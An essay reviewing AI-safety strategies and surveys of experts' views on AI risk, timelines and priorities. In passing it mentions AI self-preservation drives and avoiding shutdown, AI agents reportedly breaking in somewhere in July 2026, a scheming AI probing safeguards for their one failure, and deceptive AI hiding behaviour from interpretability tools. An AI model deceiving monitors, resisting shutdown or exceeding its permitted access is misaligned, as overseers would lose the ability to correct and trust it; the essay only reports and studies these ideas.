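With so many open questions, it makes sense for different people to prepare for different answers, as *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends. Some could develop inspection technology in case governments agree to a slowdown, while others do safety research inside companies in case they don't. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, a treaty would be impossible for a while, but vaccines and better alignment methods would still help.

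Strategies can also interfere with each other. Suppose two of them each have a 40% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64%. But if pursuing both cuts each one's chance to 20%, the combined chance is 36%, which is worse than pursuing one alone. Pursuing both stops being worthwhile when each one's chance falls below about 23%.

Convergence's researchers warn that a partial moratorium would weaken both the defences that cooperative development relies on and the lead that strategic advantage requires if it slowed only the most careful developers. They think such a failure could be much worse than never attempting a moratorium. Similarly, a government that proposes a treaty while building a secret national project will find it hard to persuade anyone that it means to stop.

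*Plan 1 and Plan 2* says its two plans are not opposed. That is mostly true of research, since a team studying how to inspect data centres doesn't hinder a team studying how to align AI. It is less true of companies and governments. As one commenter on the essay noted, someone who has given up on stopping the race and is confident about alignment has a reason to go faster, which makes stopping harder for everyone else.

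Governments can avoid some of these conflicts by restricting only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible damage. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes this limit because slowing AI research might do more harm than good.

The order in which a government tries the strategies also matters, because failed talks can shrink its lead. In the first example, the person who gives hard alignment a 60% chance thinks a slowdown has a 64% chance of ending well and the lead has a 46% chance. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of adoption, that person should try for it first unless failure would reduce the lead's chance of ending well from 46% to below about 38%. The person who gives hard alignment a 20% chance would choose the lead even if rivals had already offered to slow down.

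## What do people working on AI risk say they favour?

The most recent survey of leaders' priorities in the field dates from February 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism questioned attendees before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting it runs for people who lead work on existential risk, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The Centre is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

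The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. These figures combine two outcomes that people judge very differently, so two people who both say 25% may be trying to prevent different things. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that it might not make the future bad. In a poll by a user of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about 80% of the 21 people who answered didn't count disempowerment as "doom".

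The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median respondent saw an even chance of AGI by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Many jobs are manual, so these dates depend partly on robots. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

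The organisers also asked whether people tackling existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a few people use AI to seize lasting power, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the future good as well as safe, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents who thought AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into work on misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer.

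Finally, 58 people chose up to three sub-fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. If everyone had picked three at random, about 21% would have chosen each sub-field, so technical research fell below chance by only three or four people.

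### What "more resources" can show

The question was about where the next person or dollar should go, given current staffing and funding, so the answers don't show that these leaders have stopped worrying about misaligned AI. Suppose 90 people work on misaligned AI and ten on preventing AI-enabled coups. Someone who thinks misaligned AI deserves three times as much effort would prefer a split of 75 to 25, and someone who thinks the two deserve equal effort would prefer 50 to 50. Both would answer "less" on misaligned AI and "more" on coups, although the first still considers misaligned AI by far the bigger problem.

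Respondents may also have read the question in different ways. One critic of the survey suggested that some people assumed a fixed budget, while others voted to expand nearly everything. One respondent said that all the areas deserved much more support, so they answered according to which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less spent on countering AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it anyway.

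The score for misaligned AI is also very close to zero. An average of −0.14 across 59 people is a total of about −8, so eight people answering one step higher would have brought the average to about zero. The split by timelines is more informative because it fits the idea that people's forecasts affect what they want to work on, though it doesn't show why. People with longer timelines might expect ordinary research to solve alignment in time, or they might think today's research will be out of date before anyone needs it.

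Most importantly, the areas were dangers and fields of work, not strategies. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who wants AI to do the alignment research could both ask for more work on misaligned AI. Someone who voted for "policy and governance" could want a treaty with China or tighter export controls against it. One respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and would have given it "much more".

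The attendees' memos deal more directly with strategy. The attendees broadly agreed that preparing for several futures matters more than predicting which one will happen, and that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight. But they disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some treated automated alignment research as a workable strategy, while others questioned whether it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

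### Who was asked?

The strongest objection to the survey is that the organisers invited people who already thought alike. One critic wrote in the comments that attendees came mainly from a cluster around effective altruism and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers' reading list included widely read memos by prominent members of the cluster, which argued for giving AI-enabled takeover more priority. The critic feared an echo chamber, in which organisers invite sympathetic people, show them such memos and then report their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders.

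A second commenter named the groups that might be missing:

- people around MIRI
- people around PauseAI
- academic machine-learning researchers
- researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- people around Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to racing

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. The second commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus and expected the summit to do moderately well by that standard.

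The organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but thought the critic had exaggerated the influence of the memos. The organisers highlighted some memos at the start, but soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes, and those on the dangers of aligned AI did well. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data.

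This is a reasonable answer about the memos, and comparing early answers with late ones might settle that part of the dispute. It doesn't answer the objection about invitations, because only attendees voted. The missing groups matter a lot for a question about strategy, since MIRI and PauseAI would have added support for a halt, and people close to Anthropic might have added support for having a careful company at the frontier.

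Selection also affects the forecasts. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and people who work on AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend the summit. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of forecasts for full automation ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a stricter standard than the summit's 90% of jobs, and the researchers answered more than two years before the summit's attendees. Even allowing for these differences, the summit's range of 2031 to 2036 is much narrower.

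### The 2022 survey of theories of victory

In an older survey, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked people directly for their theory of victory, meaning their main plan for managing transformative AI so that good outcomes last. It sent the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. It also asked about 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but less specific than a particular project. Rethink Priorities first shared the results only on request, but later opened them to anyone with the link.

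Michael Aird, who helped to run the survey, described the leading answers in a 2023 podcast, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. He listed five theories of victory:

1. An international regime monitors AI and prevents unsafe development.
2. The United States and perhaps some allies do this through their own influence.
3. The leading companies put safety first, coordinate with each other and help to turn good practice into regulation.
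4. One company builds an aligned system that is just capable enough to end the most dangerous period.
5. People muddle through with many overlapping safeguards and adaptable institutions.

Aird took some of these from outside the survey, so the list doesn't show how many respondents supported each one. Deterrence by sabotage isn't on the list because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang didn't publish their version until 2025.

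For each intermediate goal, respondents said how they would feel if Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the survey, spent $5 million a year on it for at least five years. Popular goals included monitoring and securing large clusters of AI chips, convincing people at leading companies that advanced AI is dangerous, and government spending on security features in chips. Respondents also favoured better coordination between companies and a lower chance of war between great powers. They disliked extra government spending on general AI research. Several suggested goals of their own, such as outside auditors for AI companies and slower progress in AI capabilities.

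Aird warned that people might trust Open Philanthropy to pursue a goal sensibly but expect others to do harm in pursuing it. He also noted that the researchers hadn't asked respondents to rate the goals separately for each theory of victory. This matters when a goal helps one theory and hurts another. American controls on chip exports to China, for example, could strengthen a US-led regime but make an international one harder to achieve by increasing tension. Monitoring chip clusters would help both, which may be partly why it was so popular.

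The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2042. Respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT, and a member of the Rethink Priorities team has since written that the list of goals probably looks odd to today's readers because so much has changed. The researchers left out the task of building the AI safety field because they considered it obviously valuable.

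### Two polls on pausing

In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked EA Forum users to place themselves on a 21-point scale from accelerating superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. The poll received 39 votes.

| Position | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
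| Neither regulate nor subsidise | 5% |
| Accelerate AI at a safer American company | 5% |

About 60% of voters wanted AI development to stop now, later or for good. But the scale made people with conditional views choose a single point. Someone who wanted only voluntary company policies until a disaster, and then a pause, would support points 8 and 14. The average of those points is 11, a ban on training above a certain size, which that person might oppose. One voter realised after voting that they would also support several of the conditional pauses further along the scale.

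A twin poll on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, avoided this problem by letting about 30 people agree or disagree with each position separately. An immediate global pause had the strongest support, while a pause by one country alone had almost none. Voters also favoured slowing AI down heavily and pausing after a major disaster, and they strongly opposed never building AGI. The contrast between a global and a national pause, which a single question about "a pause" would not have shown, fits the worry that a country stopping alone would mostly hand its lead to others.

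Denkenberger gave a simple calculation for deciding whether to delay AGI. If dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. If building AGI now carries a 10% risk, the delay is worthwhile only if it brings that risk below about 9%. The calculation assumes that AGI would eliminate the other dangers, which another voter questioned.

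In a companion poll with 27 votes, roughly 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those accepted work on making AI more capable. People can hold this view and still want a pause, because they can think such work is permissible without thinking it is best. Neither poll measures what powerful people in effective altruism want. Denkenberger cited the results to someone who had complained that most of the movement's money and influence favoured racing, and that person replied that no large donors or major organisations had voted.

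### The 2026 polls on alignment

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls in 2026. The June round (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*) included one statement directly relevant to distributed strategies: that in a world with many powerful actors, competition would destroy more than 90% of the value that could otherwise have been kept. One commenter thought even fairly reasonable groups could use AI to negotiate with each other, while another cited models of AI races in which competition destroys most of the value.

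CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports results from its July round, in which a panel of 14 researchers answered 14 questions and the public cast 1,444 votes on 15, or about 96 on each. The question most relevant to strategy was whether deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Of the public voters, 84% agreed that they would, while the panel was nearly neutral, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. If correct, the public's view is a reason to be wary of any plan in which regulators approve stronger systems because these tools find nothing wrong.

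The panel and the public differed most over whether the next dollar should go to preventing suffering on an astronomical scale rather than preventing existential catastrophe. The panel leaned towards yes (+1.2) and the public towards no (−1.2). But a critic counted about five panellists who mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least one more who focuses on astronomical suffering. CaML accepted the criticism and said it would make the panel's leanings clearer.

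Some people also found the wording unclear. One reader of *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) didn't know how to respond because their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. A voter changed an answer considerably after reading an organiser's explanation.

### Where the surveys agree, and what they leave out

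The clearest finding across the surveys is that people in the field are divided. The summit organiser concluded that leaders hold a wide range of views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, reached a similar conclusion. It reported more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that misaligned takeover is the main threat. Support for work outside the laboratory also appears in more than one survey. Aird was surprised by how much interest in advocacy he found in 2022, and advocacy was among the summit's top priorities in 2026.

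Change over time is much harder to measure. The median date was about 2042 in the Rethink Priorities survey and 2033 at the summit, but different people were forecasting different things. The summit's score for misaligned AI also isn't directly comparable with the share of forum users who want a pause, because the score reflects views about spending and the share reflects views about policy.

Other surveys cover measures rather than strategies, or poll different people. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), 51 of 92 invited experts rated 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Supporters of a ban and supporters of an American victory could agree on many of the same safeguards, so these ratings reveal little about which strategy the experts favour. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which surveyed national security practitioners, comes closer to measuring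 a choice between strategies. It reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. The wording is awkward, but the most natural reading is that they thought the risk had already reached the level at which they would stop putting leadership first.

None of these surveys compares people's views of a ban, a verified slowdown, a lead for one actor, deterrence, automated alignment research and distributed defence on the same terms. Such a comparison would need each person's estimates of how likely each strategy is to be adopted and to succeed, and of what would happen if it were tried and failed, along with the cruxes behind those estimates. *AI 2040* comes closest, with five people's estimates for different plans, but all five had helped to write one of the plans they were judging.

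## Do training, temperament and interests explain the disagreement?

People who disagree about AI strategy often explain each other's views by training, personality or employer. A campaigner for a ban may suspect that a company researcher misses the danger because of their salary, and the researcher may suspect that the campaigner has never trained a model. Several studies bear on these suspicions, but they mostly measure how dangerous people think AI is, not which strategy they prefer, so using them to draw conclusions about strategy is partly guesswork.

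### Tools or agents?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, that future AI will have no goals of its own and that humans can always switch it off. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who saw AI as a tool also tended to want AGI sooner.

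These clusters describe beliefs that tend to go together, and many people hold some from each. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, so a link can be fairly weak.

The average answers by profession run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

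| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The professions hardly differ on whether AI will try to preserve itself, but they differ much more on whether people could still switch it off and whether today's methods lead to AGI. Both beliefs matter for strategy, since a reliable off switch makes a race look less frightening, and nobody needs to halt methods that won't lead to AGI. But every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably represents only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

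Field also asked respondents how well they knew terms from the safety literature. Only 21% knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another term was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

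Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with these ideas more than from disagreement with them. Worried people may also have more reason to read about safety. The survey included a small experiment that might have helped to decide between these explanations. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Field found no significant effect, but the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past that stage, about 22 per passage. An experiment that small could have detected only a large change in opinion.

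### Personality and values

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey by the company AE Studio of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the forum LessWrong. Compared with a sample of the general population, the researchers scored higher on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion), openness to new ideas, conscientiousness and extraversion. They cared a lot about compassion and little about tradition. About 55% were politically progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative.

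This may help explain who joins the field, but not why its members disagree with each other. Berg and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict each person's opinions from their personality and moral scores, and it did significantly better than chance. More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI, and the most useful score for predicting whether a person did was how much they valued individual liberty. That is plausible, because a pause gives governments power over private research. But the result shows only that the model relied on this score most, not how strongly valuing liberty affects people's views or in which direction. Berg and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and call for others to replicate it.

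Their clearest finding is that researchers misjudge one another's views. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly thought colleagues saw safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible. Someone who defers to this imagined consensus could favour an emergency strategy that most of the field doesn't think is urgent.

### What eight weeks of argument didn't settle

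The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive attempt to find the source of the disagreement. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

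At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussion accounted for little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

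Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

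Much of the dispute was about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years were close, at 40% and 30% respectively. Someone who expects to have four centuries to prepare has little reason to support an emergency halt, even if they take the danger seriously.

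The definition of catastrophe also widened the gap. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left billions of people alive and powerless wouldn't have counted. One commenter on the results estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

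In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026, including steps the speakers left unstated. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the points where the reasoning behind each pair first diverged. About 40% of these points concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and only 11% values.

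So the two sides mostly want the same things and expect different results. But Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said, which may not be what convinced them. The podcast guests were also arguing about whether AI is dangerous, a debate that reveals few differences in values because nearly everyone opposes extinction. Values probably matter more in choosing a strategy, for example when people weigh American dominance against a future shared with China, or liberty against inspections.

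### Habits of thought

The worried participants in the 2023 exercise were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out other species.

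This difference can produce a large gap in risk estimates. Suppose that an argument, if sound, implies a 60% risk of catastrophe, while the track record of new technologies implies 0.1%. Someone who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound should put the risk at about 30%, while someone who gives it a 1% chance should put the risk at about 0.7%. They could agree about every step of the argument and still choose different strategies, because one of them has seen many clever arguments fail and so trusts this one less.

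So far, events have not clearly favoured either habit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, after 38 of its 172 questions had been answered. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Yet participants' overall accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their views on existential risk. Simple trend extrapolation also beat the typical participant, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. For AI, trusting the record could mean expecting a steep trend to continue rather than expecting little change.

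A related split concerns theory and experiment. Nine of the 17 experts whom Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that the field relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments. One of them, Alex Turner, pointed out that older arguments were about an AI that behaved like a literal-minded genie, whereas language models usually understand what people mean. Turner would like slower progress but opposes a pause, which he sees as a panicked response to baseless theories.

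People who learn mainly from experiments have a reason to stay close to the frontier, where the most informative models are. People who trust theory more may prefer to halt before an experiment goes wrong. These preferences can also change with circumstances. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work by arguing that there were once no capable general models to test, but he said the best work was now all empirical. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so its critics' views are better represented than its members'.

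Security specialists are also known for assuming that somebody is looking for the weakest point, while other engineers more often plan for accidents. If trouble comes at random, a safeguard that works in 999 out of 1,000 situations will usually hold, and people can repair it after a failure. The same safeguard offers little protection against a scheming AI that can search for the one situation where it fails.

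Hubinger told McLean that only understanding a model's internal workings could reliably rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra thought that testing a model's outward behaviour might provide 85% of what people need, and that there might not be time to do better. That level of protection would be excellent against accidents but might fail against a capable opponent. Similarly, in an example from Koçak and colleagues, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with attacks, much as spam filters do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of superintelligence to keeping extremely complex software free of bugs for a century.

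People who expect an enemy don't all favour the same strategy, however. Those who see the AI as the enemy distrust any plan in which regulators approve a system because it passed their tests, so they lean towards a halt. Those who see China as the enemy lean towards keeping a lead, because they expect China to cheat on a halt.

People also disagree about who has to prove what. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause, told McLean that unless she knew why AI couldn't cause problems, she would assume it could, and that this was unacceptable. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, argues that the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low when the possible harm is so great. Two regulators could agree that a new model carries a 20% risk of disaster and still reach opposite decisions, if one stops projects only when disaster is more likely than not and the other allows them only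 when the risk is below 1%.

Some of the people most worried about AI blame the calm of other machine-learning researchers on four mental habits:

- They confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. For a toll bridge, it is prudent to expect little revenue but also to build for heavy traffic.
- They wait for an unmistakable alarm, although any warning will probably be open to dispute.
- They expect advanced AI to resemble familiar systems.
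- They think of extinction as an abstract idea, without picturing the deaths of people they know.

These are observations by one side about the other, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Critics reply that many researchers give little weight to abstract arguments, rather than lacking courage or imagination. On that view, a researcher who writes "10%" in a survey may be giving a number on request, without a settled belief that would call for action. Someone who fears tyranny could also shift the burden of proof to the other side by demanding proof that the institutions enforcing a ban would never abuse their power, which nobody could provide.

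### Does profession matter?

Profession seems to matter less for forecasts than people might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), based on its continuing panel of AI experts, reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy professionals. Superforecasters and experts gave mostly similar answers, although experts tended to expect more progress where the two differed. The institute later reported that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. These results make the large gap in the 2023 exercise harder to attribute to forecasting as a profession, since the organisers had chosen its participants for their disagreement.

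That comparison doesn't separate out security specialists, lawyers, diplomats or philosophers, so the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about the limits of very advanced systems. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whom McLean interviewed, was most worried that AI systems would fail to follow social and legal rules, and that people would then stop trusting banks, courts and each other. That concern is a reason to prefer strong public institutions to a plan that deals only with AI takeover. Hadfield's training may have helped her notice a danger that others overlook, rather than biasing her.

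Stereotypes about professions can also be wrong. A machine-learning researcher and two technology executives wrote the best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage, and defence analysts at RAND were among its critics. The six people who worked on the scenario *AI 2040* still disagree widely about the risk of takeover.

A strategy can also change who joins a field. In the 2023 online debate about a pause, a contributor who worked at OpenAI described two possible futures for AI safety. In one, the field resembles early hacker culture and attracts the people who best understand the latest models, who are ready to help write regulation when the public demands it. In the other, it resembles the environmental movement, reaching more people but becoming angrier and more hostile to useful technical work. The contributor feared that campaigning for a pause would lead to the second. A reader replied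 that one could just as easily imagine the hackers achieving too little while the campaigners won laws and billions of dollars in research funding. Both futures were deliberately exaggerated, but they help explain why people who want slower progress may still dislike protests.

### Employers and funders

Five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Daniel Filan compared them with three oil companies founded by people worried about climate change. Three interviewees complained that the safety community was too close to these companies. Many safety researchers work there, so they may want their employer to reach AGI first. Contracts can also limit what they say about their employer, sometimes for life.

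The problem is greater if technical safety research is concentrated in Anthropic, as *Have we already lost?* suggests. Researchers there can study the strongest models, but fewer experts would be free to contradict the company in public. Many of the field's best-informed people would also have money, friendships and reputations tied to the strategy of keeping a careful company at the frontier.

There is little direct evidence that employment changes people's minds. During the debate about a pause, one reader recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google, and gradually more cynical again after leaving. This is one person's memory, but a survey could look for the same kind of change in others.

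Other strategies create interests too. A group that raises money to campaign for a ban would find it awkward to tell its donors that alignment looks easy. Richard Ngo told McLean that the safety movement as a whole was too inclined to seek money and influence, and that outsiders struggle to distinguish its stated motives from a desire for power. Elmore suspected that many researchers had persuaded themselves that the work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world.

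Organizations that run or fund studies of the field have interests of their own. AE Studio, which wants people to pursue neglected approaches to alignment, concluded from its survey that such approaches deserve more attention. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the 2023 exercise and helped to choose the worried group. These interests don't make the data wrong, but they are a good reason to look at the numbers before the interpretation.

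It is also easy to invent an interest to explain almost any opinion. The heads of AI companies expect considerably faster progress than Forecasting Research Institute panellists do. They may be trying to attract investors, they may have started companies because they were already optimistic, or they may have seen stronger models than anyone else. The underestimates in the 2022 tournament are some evidence for the last explanation. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a *Nature* editorial suggested that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. But denying the danger could help them in the same ways, so their interests don't show which opinion is sincere.

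### Cause, self-selection and truth

Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly split on whether a careful company at the frontier does more good than harm. If 30% of the supporters and 10% of the critics join one, its staff will be 75% supporters, while support among everyone else will fall to 44%. Nobody will have changed their mind, but an outsider might conclude that the company had persuaded its employees.

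Self-selection can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment of about 50% before the event started, so the event couldn't have caused that estimate. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a very similar question. Self-selection also affects the surveys by Field and AE Studio, because people who care about the subject are more likely to answer.

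Separating the two requires following people over time. Researchers could record the views of applicants to AI companies, campaign groups and government institutes, and ask again two years later. Comparing those who were hired with those who narrowly missed out would give a rough estimate of how the job itself affected their views. Similarly, a course on alignment could admit some qualified applicants by lottery and compare their later views with those of the applicants who weren't drawn.

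Even proof that something influenced a belief wouldn't show that the belief was false. Being paid by an AI company may lead a researcher to think alignment is tractable, and the researcher may still be right. Anyone who can check the argument or experiment behind a belief should judge it directly.

A person's interests matter more when others have to take their word for something. Suppose outsiders think a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and an insider calls it safe. An impartial insider might say this 90% of the time if the model is safe and 20% of the time if it isn't, so outsiders should raise their estimate to 82%. An insider with a stake in the company might say it 95% of the time if the model is safe and 70% of the time if it isn't, which should raise the estimate to only 58%. The stake makes the reassurance weaker, but it is still evidence of safety. If the insider with a stake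 instead called the model unsafe, outsiders should put the chance that it is unsafe at 86%, close to the 89% they should reach if the impartial insider said so.

### Arguing more usefully

People who disagree could begin by writing down what would change their minds, and by how much, before they see the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, has to equal the original 25%. People break this rule if they expect good news to reassure them but don't plan to worry more if it fails to arrive. People who disagree about strategies could do the same by naming the result that would make them stop supporting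 a ban or a race.

Having people argue the other side is also worthwhile, but it shouldn't be expected to produce agreement, since both groups in 2023 could already do it well. Results in other fields have been somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise.

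In 2023, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers had changed their minds. Relying on peers is sensible if they have learned something new, but it can leave everyone waiting for someone else to change their mind first. Anonymous polls would help, because people who answered privately at the same time would find out what their colleagues thought without having to guess. AE Studio's results suggest that they often guess wrong.

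Questioning the same 22 people again would also be useful. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023.
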